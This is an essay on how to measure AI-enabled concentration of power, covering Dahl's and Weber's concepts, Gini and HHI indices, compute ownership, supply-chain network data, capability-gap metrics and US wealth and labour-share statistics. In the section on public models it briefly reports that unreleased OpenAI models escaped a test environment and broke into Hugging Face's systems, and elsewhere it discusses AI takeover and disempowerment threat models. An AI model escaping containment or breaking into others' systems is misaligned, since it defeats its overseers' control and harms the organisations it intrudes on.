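# Measuring AI-enabled concentration of power, and whether a measure needs an account of human capacities

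## What a measure of concentrated power has to count

AI-enabled concentration of power is a state in which AI leaves a few people, companies or governments holding most of the power in a society or in the world. Researchers have proposed several measures to tell whether such a state is approaching. Some track who owns the computing hardware that AI runs on. Others track wealth, who makes decisions, or what ordinary people can still do with their lives. These measures can produce different results for the same society, largely because their designers mean different things by power.

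Power has always been unequal, but rulers have always needed helpers. The sociologist Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, observed that anyone who commands many people normally needs a staff, and that the staff obeys for its own reasons: custom, personal ties, pay, ideals, or belief in the ruler's right to rule. A staff can also refuse. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) applies this point to AI. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and ordinary people have had bargaining power because economies needed their labour and armies needed their service. AI systems that do the work of soldiers, officials and employees would weaken both checks.

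In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Hadshar also says power might stay spread out, because commercial competition may keep good models in many hands and automating AI research may never give one developer a lasting lead. Whether power is becoming more concentrated is partly an empirical question, and settling it requires an agreed measure.

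### Power over and power to

Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Dahl (1957) turned a similar idea into a quantity. He said A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn left has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

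Dahl's amount of power, M, is a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Suppose the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if the President stays silent. The President's power over the Senate, by this means and on this matter, is the difference, 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor doesn't change that probability, so the professor has no power by that means. A threat to fail the student raises it to 0.99, which gives the professor a power of 0.98. M can also be negative, when an order makes the act less likely, as with a son who goes swimming because his father told him to mow the lawn.

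Dahl distinguished the amount of an actor's power from its base, the resources the actor can draw on, and from its scope, the responses the actor can get from others. Most figures people cite about AI and power, such as shares of chips or capital, describe a base. Dahl thought studying bases was useful, but held that comparing two actors' bases compares their power only to the extent that one can infer from the bases how other people will respond. A measure of power based on AI hardware therefore rests on an assumption, often unstated, about what the hardware lets its owner get others to do.

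Weber's and Dahl's definitions both concern *power over*, one actor's ability to change what another actor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets against them a tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, for whom power was a person's present means of getting some future good. This is *power to*: an actor's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not others resist. Some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the ability to impose one's will. Others think the two are different things that happen to share a word. (The political theorist C. B. Macpherson drew a related line, between using one's own capacities and benefiting from other people's.)

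The distinction between power over others and power to do things affects how a measure should add power up. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks whether one party's gain in power has to mean another's loss. It does when the gain is in illegitimate power over someone, which Bales terms domination, because domination requires a person who suffers it. Legitimate power over others is different. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit, and it would be odd to say that this takes power away from them. Power to do things can also grow for one party without shrinking for another. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more as a result, and everyone whose health improves can do more too.

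Even if AI gives some actors a great deal of power to do things, it therefore does not follow that everyone else will lose power. That conclusion depends on the actors gaining power over other people, so the argument needs a reason to expect that they will use their abilities against others, perhaps to direct their labour or to stop them from becoming a threat.

Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, social ties and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Because Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, disenfranchisement applies to humanity as a whole, and humanity would not count as disenfranchised if a single human dictator kept that influence. Anyone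 worried about a small group of humans in control has to apply the term to individual people instead, or to a majority of them.

### Two definitions of the feared outcome

Under Hadshar's definition, power is concentrated when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Using AI to seize one national government would not meet this definition, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. Hadshar treats such a seizure as a possible step toward concentrated power.

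Stead and Hobbs start from a conception of power close to Weber's, in which an actor has power if it can get the results it wants even when other people resist. Their definition of extreme concentration has three parts. AI must enable a single actor or small group to *acquire* enough power, whether economic, political, military or epistemic (control over facts and knowledge). That actor or group must use the power to severely *disempower* a majority of people. The result must become *entrenched* in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

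The two definitions give different results in some cases. If a small council makes every important decision for ten years and then loses office in an election it could not prevent, there was extreme concentration for ten years on Hadshar's definition. Stead and Hobbs would not count it, because the order turned out to be reversible. Another council might rule permanently but share the wealth, so that most people live better than the very rich do today. Hadshar still counts this as concentration, because most people have no say. Under the three-part definition, the answer depends on what disempowering someone means. These people have lost little if it means incapacitating them, but if it means taking away their influence over common decisions, they have lost nearly all of it. Stead and Hobbs list political disempowerment beside the economic, military and epistemic kinds, so they would presumably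 count this case, but their definition does not specify how much of one kind makes up for how little of another.

The longer definition still has some merit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that an account must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Disempowerment and entrenchment roughly cover those two points. The drawback is that a snapshot of who holds what can provide evidence only about acquisition. Entrenchment is a claim about what would happen if people tried to undo the arrangement, which is much harder to observe. Existing tests of AI models do not provide the missing evidence either. *PowerBench* (2026), which cites the three-part definition, measures how much language models help users who seek to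 shift power, but does not measure the outcome of concentration.

Concentration also differs from a change in who holds power. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of working notes, Hadshar distinguishes power concentration, where a small number of actors end up with most of the power, from a power shift, where many actors still hold it but none of them is human. Power can also shift among humans without becoming more concentrated, as when it passes from one set of a thousand families to another. Most concentration statistics would miss this change because they depend only on the sizes of the shares. Someone who fears that people in general will lose power, whoever gains it, also needs to track particular groups over time.

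### Holders, quantities and units

A measure of concentration needs a list of holders, a number for each, and a rule for summarizing the list. Whoever builds the measure has to decide who the holders are, what to count, in what unit, and which rule to use.

A measure of concentrated power has to specify who the holders are. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of some resource, and the first and third are in one country and the other two in another, then the two countries have 60 and 40 percent. Both lists are correct. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, argues that for the refining of raw materials, at the far upstream end, the relevant holder is a country with a near-monopoly, which exercises its power through export licences rather than prices. Ownership also affects the list. If the largest company controls the two smallest, there are really two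 holders, with 70 and 30 percent. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of such measures, describes an index that, unlike the classical concentration measures, follows control through chains of companies.

A measure of concentrated power also has to separate who makes decisions from who profits, because a population can be rich and still have no vote, as in the earlier example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits into a single category of risk. That may be harmless in a survey, but it would blur the distinction in a measure.

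Even votes, a resource closely tied to power, are not the same as power. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the political scientist Riker (1964) compared five formal definitions of power, including one by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik. Under their definition, voters join a group one at a time, in every possible order. A voter is decisive in an order if their arrival turns the group from losing to winning, and their power is the fraction of orders in which they are decisive. If four voters hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the votes and winning requires more than half, the largest voter is decisive in 10 of the 24 possible orders, the next two in 6 each and the smallest in 2. The voter with 30 percent therefore has the same power as the voter with 20. If the largest voter's share rises to 51 percent, that voter is decisive in all 24 orders and the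 others have no power, although they still hold 49 percent of the votes.

Dahl saw the unit of measurement as the most serious problem. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying. In his view, no one could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine the scope of power, the number of people it reaches and the change in probability into one scale. Counting the people affected is not enough either, since winning over 49 undergraduates is hardly equivalent to winning over 49 senators. The researcher has to specify which cases count as comparable, given the purpose of the research.

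Dahl, James March and Nasatir ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They used each senator's recorded vote as a stand-in for what he had done beforehand, of which no record existed. Senator Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but came near the bottom on tax and economic policy. Senator Millikin, who ranked second on tax and economic policy, was in the lowest third on foreign policy. To produce a single ranking of "power in the Senate", they would have had to decide how much foreign policy matters relative to tax.

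The difficulty is worse for a measure of concentration than for a ranking, because concentration depends on shares, and shares require a total. Riker noticed that some definitions of power provide a total and others do not. If three people have equal chances of settling an outcome and no influence on each other, each has a third of the power by Shapley and Shubik's definition, under which the shares always sum to one. But by Dahl's definition, each has zero power over each of the others, so there is no power to divide into shares and its concentration is undefined.

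The philosopher Iris Marion Young raised a more general objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She argued that power is a relation between people, and that to speak of its distribution is to treat it as something people own in larger or smaller amounts. She added that this picture makes domination look like power in the hands of a few, whereas in modern industrial societies power is widely dispersed and domination is still common. Dahl agreed that power is a relation and still assigned amounts to it, so her first point does not rule out measurement, though it is a reason to be careful when describing power in terms of shares. Her second point seems right, so a low score for concentration is compatible with a good deal of domination.

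### Top shares, the Gini coefficient and the HHI

Suppose someone has made all these choices and arrived at four holders with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. There are three common ways to summarize these shares.

The *top share* is the portion held by the largest holder or holders. Here the largest holder has 40 percent and the largest two have 70 percent. This measure is easy to understand, but it leaves out how the rest is divided.

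The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. Take every pair of holders, including each holder paired with itself, find the average gap between their shares, and divide by twice the average share:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × n² × average share)

In the example, the average gap is 12.5 points and the average share is 25, so G is 12.5 ÷ (2 × 25), or 0.25. A G of 0 means all holders have equal shares. If one holder has everything, G is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as the number of holders, n, grows.

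The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the four holders, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight. The index runs from near 0, with very many small holders, to 10,000, with a single one. American competition authorities use it to judge mergers. They class a market as moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page. Those thresholds concern competition in markets, and nobody has shown that they are meaningful for political power. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives a reading that carries over more easily to other settings, the number of equal holders that would produce the same score. Ten equal firms score 1,000, as in the Minneapolis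 Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000), and the four holders' score of 3,000 is equivalent to 3.3 equal holders.

The three summaries can disagree sharply:

| Shares (percent) | Top share | Gini | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 40, and sixty holders with 1 each | 40 | 0.38 | 1,660 | 6.0 |
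| 40, 30, 20, 10, and 96 people with nothing | 40 | 0.97 | 3,000 | 3.3 |

When two rulers hold equal power, the Gini coefficient is zero, meaning perfect equality, even though the HHI is high. Adding 96 people who have nothing to the original four raises the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.97 but doesn't change the HHI. The HHI is therefore the better guide to how few holders there are. The Gini coefficient also reflects the people who have been left out, as long as the data include them.

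All three use shares, so none of them shows the total amount of power. Suppose four people start with 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of "power to", and some years later, after AI has made everyone more productive, they have 70, 20, 6 and 4. The HHI has risen from 3,000 to 5,352, but each person can do more than before, the last one four times as much. Whether that person has gained overall depends on what the units stand for, since more computing time is poor compensation for losing a livelihood or a vote. This raises the question of whether anyone can measure power without first saying which human capacities or needs matter.

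## Indicators of AI resources and capability

A stock of AI chips is a base of power in Dahl's sense, and one of the few that outsiders can roughly count. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute, at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### Owners and users of compute

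Epoch AI uses sales figures to estimate how many AI chips each large company has. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue in recent years. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the big buyers, checks the result against each company's capital spending, and adjusts some figures, as when it raised Meta's share for the past year. It then assigns Nvidia's chips in the same proportions and adds those made by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch converts all the chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, based on their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast by this measure counts as two H100s, even if it does less than twice the work on a real task. The estimate of the largest customers' combined share is probably more reliable than the estimate for any single company, because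 Nvidia discloses roughly what they spent together but not what each of them spent.

Google was the largest owner, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of that came from chips Google designed itself. If the other four companies split their 46 percent equally, the five contribute 625 + 4 × 132, or about 1,150, to a rough HHI. This is a minimum, because an unequal split would raise the score, and so would including the smaller owners. If the HHI is calculated by country instead, the United States alone contributes at least 71², or about 5,000, because all five companies are American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, which is less than any one of the top American owners.

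Owning compute is also different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A list of owners would therefore give both companies a share close to zero. By use, OpenAI had about 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, on an estimate from Epoch AI. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half. Google's chips, for their part, serve its own AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers, so Google's 25 percent overstates what its researchers can use. Which list is the better guide to power depends on the rental contracts, and in particular on whether the owner can cut the tenant off. (Who commands the companies that own the hardware is a separate question, about decisions.)

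These shares can also go out of date quickly. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth held steady at 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest year would provide about 60 percent of all the computing capacity ever sold. A company that stopped buying for a year would lose more than half of its share, and a newcomer could build a large share in the same time.

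### A map of the industry's deals

AI companies also depend on each other for money, data, models and customers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to record these ties across the whole industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of each developer's partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then read each page twice and extracted every relationship it found between two organisations, along with the relationship's type, direction and part of the industry.

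The result covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same organisation, dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, and counted each type of relationship between the same two parties at most once a month. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field they examined. One marked a deal as proposed when it was already in force, and they could not check the sources of the other four.

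To measure concentration, they kept only established links between companies and defined a company's share as its portion of all the links. These are their results for the whole period, with the HHI converted to the 10,000-point scale:

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth (percent) | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0 | 200 | 51.0 |
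| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8 | 120 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2 | 250 | 39.7 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5 | 540 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1 | 260 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6 | 360 | 27.6 |

The network of 3,677 companies has a Gini coefficient of 0.835, which suggests extreme concentration, but an HHI of 200, which would not worry any competition authority. The measures differ because thousands of the companies have only a handful of links each, which raises the Gini coefficient and hardly affects the HHI. The top tenth of companies hold 80 percent of the links, but that is about 368 companies, which is not the kind of small group that worries people about AI. Compute and hardware is the most concentrated part of the network on every measure, and models come next.

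The HHI is also low partly because of how Cen and colleagues count links. Every link has two ends, so a company that took part in every deal in the industry would still hold only half of the total. All links also count equally, so Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, adds one link for the month, as would a minor software partnership. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. The search method, by contrast, adds to the inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, because every search began with one of 36 developers, and those developers are bound to turn up more often than companies that nobody searched for.

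The trend is harder to read. Between December 2022 and June 2026 the number of companies and links per quarter rose steadily, fastest from late 2024 into early 2025. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 and then rose. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is increasing, and they cite a third measure that also drifted upward: 1/HHI, the number of equal holders. By their own definition, however, a higher 1/HHI means a more equal distribution, so this measure contradicts their conclusion. (If they meant the HHI itself, all three measures would agree, but the text names its reciprocal.)

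All three can rise together. Suppose an industry starts with ten companies that each have 10 percent of the links. Later it has a hundred companies, twenty with 4 percent each and eighty with 0.25 percent each. The Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.6 and the top tenth's share from 10 to 40 percent, yet the number of equal holders has also risen, from 10 to about 31. The industry has gained many small companies, but it also has more large ones. If the reported figures are correct, something similar happened in AI, where the gap between companies with many links and those with few widened, but links did not become concentrated in fewer companies.

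The map is more informative about each organisation's position. Google has the most links, while Nvidia can reach the most companies in two steps down the supply chain. Cen and colleagues also grouped the organisations into clusters with many shared partners and looked for those that connect one cluster to another, since the failure of one of these would affect many others. In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 partners outside its own cluster, and AMD, in second place, has 48. Some financial ties are circular, which a list of shares would not show because it treats each holder separately. For example, Microsoft invested in the Abu Dhabi company G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

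Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by whether they mostly supply others or mostly buy. The chip manufacturer TSMC is at the top, while the United States, its federal agencies and its military are near the bottom, because they buy AI products and supply few. An organisation can rank low and still have power. The same dataset records that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government used its legal authority to apply pressure, and a map of who supplies whom doesn't include that authority.

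### Concentrated layers and market power

Measuring output instead of deals gives far higher scores. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates an HHI for each layer of the supply chain, from AI models down to minerals:

| Layer | HHI |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory (fast memory for AI chips) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 |
| Advanced packaging (joining chips and memory into one unit) | 8,100 |
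| Graphite processing | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Leading-edge lithography (printing circuits on chips) | 10,000 |

Model developers get most of the public attention, but they are in the least concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. In lithography, a single company makes all the machines. This concentration does not by itself show that power over AI lies with whoever controls these inputs.

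Economists have good reasons to resist that step, and the paper reviews several of them. Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing its customers. A firm may have a large share because it is better or cheaper than its rivals, and it may keep that share only while that remains true. The score also depends on where one draws the market's boundaries. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens shops in many towns, which increases its national share but gives shoppers in each town one more place to go.

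The paper replies that each layer is a single step in making an AI system, with few or no substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. This answers the objection about boundaries well, but it does not show how long a bottleneck would last if its owner tried to exploit it. The paper's findings on minerals suggest that some bottlenecks might not last. For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of common aluminium ores. One country dominates its production because it built the plants, and other countries could build them too, given time and money.

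A supplier's power also depends on what it can threaten to do. Gallium is such a small part of the cost of a chip that even a steep rise in its price would barely affect the chip's price. But the supplier can also refuse to sell, which could give it a great deal of power over a buyer with no alternative and no stockpile, and much less over one that has either. An HHI for gallium is the same in both cases.

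### One gap, two metrics

Compute matters for power largely because of the AI capability it provides. It is therefore useful to know how far the best models are ahead of those that everyone else can afford, and whether the gap is growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows that the answer can depend on the choice of metric, even when two metrics measure nearly the same thing.

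Suppose an AI model works through a task step by step, and one mistake at any step ruins the result. If it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. Now compare a leading developer with a follower at two points in time:

| | Leader's error | Follower's error | Gap in error | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Gap in length |
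|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 69 steps | 34 steps | 35 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 693 steps | 173 steps | 520 steps |

The gap between the leading model and the follower is shrinking when measured by error rate but growing when measured by task length, and both descriptions are accurate.

A developer with a fixed budget still improves, because chips get cheaper and training methods get better. On the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, these two trends together multiply what a fixed budget can buy by about 3.8 every year. A leading developer gets the same benefit and also triples its spending each year, so what it can buy grows by a factor of about 11. The ratio between what the two developers can buy grows without limit. But if the metric has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100 percent, both developers approach it and the gap between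 their scores eventually closes.

If the metric has no ceiling, the gap generally lasts unless the metric grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm. After t years, the two developers' compute is proportional to 11ᵗ and 3.8ᵗ. The logarithms of these amounts move apart but keep a fixed ratio, so taking logarithms again gives two numbers with a fixed difference. A metric that grows at this rate therefore keeps a constant gap, and one that grows faster, such as task length, has a widening gap.

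Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their formula starts both developers level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Two years later, the leader succeeds at one-hour tasks 51 percent of the time and the follower 29 percent, a gap of 22 points. That gap widens to 33 points after four years, then narrows to 7 after eight. The gap in time horizon keeps growing, from about 42 minutes after two years to 10 hours after four and 1,300 hours after eight. They present these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, but the figures show that a follower can fall further behind for years even on a metric where it eventually catches up.

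The right metric depends on what people will use the AI for. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a larger chess computer helps someone who wants to beat another chess computer but not someone who only wants to beat humans. Likewise, if the danger is that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the metric needs to show whether a model passes that threshold, and cheap models may eventually pass it too. In a winner-takes-all contest, a tiny lead can be worth as much as a huge one, and a metric that shows two rivals converging would not reflect this.

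Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size. A ten-point gain on a benchmark may be a large improvement at one end of the scale and a small one at the other. Anyone who reports that a lead has doubled has therefore already judged how much each improvement counts.

### What compute and public models leave out

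An alternative to benchmarks is to compare how much compute each developer used to train its models. Outsiders usually estimate this by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of top speed achieved in practice. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An error in any of the four numbers produces a proportional error in the result. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

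More compute tends to produce better models, but the returns diminish steeply. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one standard scaling law, halving a model's error takes about 90 times as much compute. On that relationship, a developer with twice its rival's compute would have an error rate only about 10 percent lower, all else being equal.

Developers with the same training compute can produce models of different capability, because their training methods and data differ. Fogelson and colleagues use growth rates that imply better methods and data make a given amount of compute about 2.8 times as effective each year. A developer whose methods and data are a year ahead could therefore match a rival with nearly three times its compute, even though a ranking by training compute would put the rival far ahead. Compute is still worth tracking as a resource, but it is a poor measure of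 how far one developer leads another.

Secrecy also weakens the argument that followers catch up. Fogelson and colleagues assume that better algorithms eventually reach everyone, but note that followers would progress more slowly if leading companies kept their discoveries secret.

Benchmarks have a different limitation, because outsiders can normally test only the models that a company chooses to make available. Cheaper models with openly published weights have often matched the leading ones in less than a year, but that lag is measured between release dates. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a rival that appears to be three months behind is really nine months behind. The gap can also be smaller than it appears if the trailing company has a better model that it hasn't released.

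Anthropic's own index of AI capability had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when its Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, no public comparison would have shown the jump. In July 2026, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outsiders learned something about the models from that breach.

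Google has offered early versions of its models to selected partners, including Accenture, Deloitte and McKinsey, so a few companies have the advantage of access to unreleased models. Evaluators can get access to internal information, on the developer's terms. Anthropic gave METR an internal review and answered more than two dozen of its questions about a risk report. Even so, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs that AI is speeding up research. This evidence would be the most useful for measuring a developer's lead, because one whose models speed up its own research could pull further ahead before releasing anything.

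### From AI capability to power over people

Even if outsiders could test every model, released or not, they would still need to know which AI capabilities help one person change what another person does. *The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021) starts from Dahl's definition of power and adds that exercising power takes work. Someone who punishes speeding has to find out who was speeding. A ruler who wants to persuade people has to compose a message and get it to them. Anything that does this work better or more cheaply can increase power.

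Shevlane and Dafoe describe four common ways to influence behaviour: making an action difficult or impossible, attaching rewards or penalties to it, giving instructions, and persuading. In each case someone has to collect information about the person, work out what it means and how to respond, and carry out the response. A speed camera does all of this for one simple rule. It measures a car's speed, compares it with the limit, reads the number plate, finds the driver's address and triggers a fine. Older computers could apply only rules that reduce to numbers or exact matches, but AI can help apply a rule such as "be polite to customers".

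They single out four AI capabilities that are useful across all of these methods:

- working with many kinds of data, such as speech, video and ordinary text;
- identifying people by their face, voice, writing or walk;
- judging behaviour against a standard, for example whether someone in a crowd is rioting or just trying to reach a shop;
- predicting how a person will respond to different rewards, restrictions or messages.

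They think identification gets too much attention relative to the other three capabilities and has less room to improve. They also argue that the AI research that bears on power extends beyond small areas such as facial recognition or lip-reading. The four capabilities come from the field's central work on language, vision and planning, so a measure that tracked only surveillance products would miss most of the relevant research.

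Earlier technologies had similar effects. The US government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but with punched-card machines it finished the more complicated 1890 census in two. In 1911, the same kind of machine let the British state ask for the first time how many children each household had, and compare the answers across fathers' occupations. The telegraph let governments direct diplomats and naval officers who had previously acted on their own judgement, and one American admiral complained that it had turned him into an errand boy.

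In these examples power grew in different ways. An actor may reach more people, succeed more often, or control more of what each person does. Dahl thought nobody could combine these quantities on a single scale, so a list of relevant AI capabilities does not produce a number for power. But researchers can use such a list to look for signs that employers, police forces and governments are using AI to monitor, judge and direct more people, more closely, than they could before.

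The argument also has limits, which Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge. It concerns deliberate influence by one actor over another, and leaves out the influence of ideologies and the advantages people have because of their position in society. It also mostly leaves out the power to do things, such as designing a drug or running a factory without workers.

Shevlane and Dafoe's most important point for measurement is that AI is never sufficient for power by itself. A speed camera works because the state has the legal authority to issue fines, and employers can reward people because they have money. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that spreading AI capabilities will not necessarily spread power, and that in many areas AI will strengthen those who already have authority. If every employer and employee got the same AI model, an employer could use it to read every message and score every shift, and then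 decide whom to promote or dismiss. An employee could use it to check the contract or look for another job, but could not dismiss the employer. An indicator of AI capability would show the two as equal, even though the employer's power over the employee may well have grown.

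## Indicators of wealth and income

An employer's advantage over an employee with the same AI model comes partly from money, which economists measure far more thoroughly than they measure AI. Three statistics are relevant to whether AI is concentrating money: workers' share of income, capital owners' share of income, and the richest people's share of wealth. In the United States, workers' share of income is at or near its lowest on record, and the richest people's share of wealth is at its highest. Neither fact shows that AI is the cause, or that power has shifted as much as money has.

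### The labour share and the capital share

The *labour share* is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay, including benefits and employers' pension contributions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Self-employed people's income is difficult to classify because it combines pay for their work with a return on their capital, such as a plumber's tools. The bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector, and treats the rest of their income as a return on capital. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

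The national accounts offer a simpler ratio, employees' pay divided by gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from domestic production. This ratio covers government employees but includes no estimate for the work of the self-employed. It was 50.9 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 49.6 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. If it stays there, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The two series have different scopes, so the difference between 53.0 percent in one and 49.6 percent in the other does not show a decline.

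The labour share can fall while real wages rise. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, pay per hour rose by 1.0 percent after inflation. Over the same period, the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 2.4 percent while the price of that unit rose by 4.1 percent, so the labour share fell by about 1.7 percent, or roughly 0.9 percentage points.

The *capital share* is the percentage of income that goes to owners as profits, interest and rents. People often estimate it by subtracting the labour share from 100 percent, which overstates it. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), the economist Ray Perryman notes that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income replaces worn-out equipment and about another 10 cents goes to taxes. After these deductions, profits, interest and rents have risen from about 17 percent of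 net income in 2000 to 22.6 percent. The deduction for equipment matters more as companies buy AI hardware, because a data centre that needs new chips every few years adds less to its owner's income than gross figures suggest.

### Top wealth shares

Income is what people receive over a year, whereas wealth is what they own at one moment, minus their debts. No American authority keeps a register of everyone's wealth, so the Federal Reserve estimates how it is distributed. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes the method. Every three years, the Federal Reserve surveys a sample of households about what they own and owe. It adjusts the answers to match the definitions in the national balance sheet, fills in the quarters between surveys, and forecasts the quarters since the last one. It then multiplies the national total for each kind of asset by each group's estimated share.

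The richest 1 percent of American households hold 32.5 percent of household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3 percent, according to the latest estimate (Beren, 2026). The top 1 percent's share was 22.5 percent in 1990 (CT Mirror, 2026). The group consists of about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each.

The top 0.1 percent of US households, about 137,000, hold some 15 percent of total household wealth, an average of over $200 million each, according to *Már nem elég tehetősnek lenni Amerikában* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Their wealth has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026). So wealth is becoming more concentrated within the top 1 percent as well.

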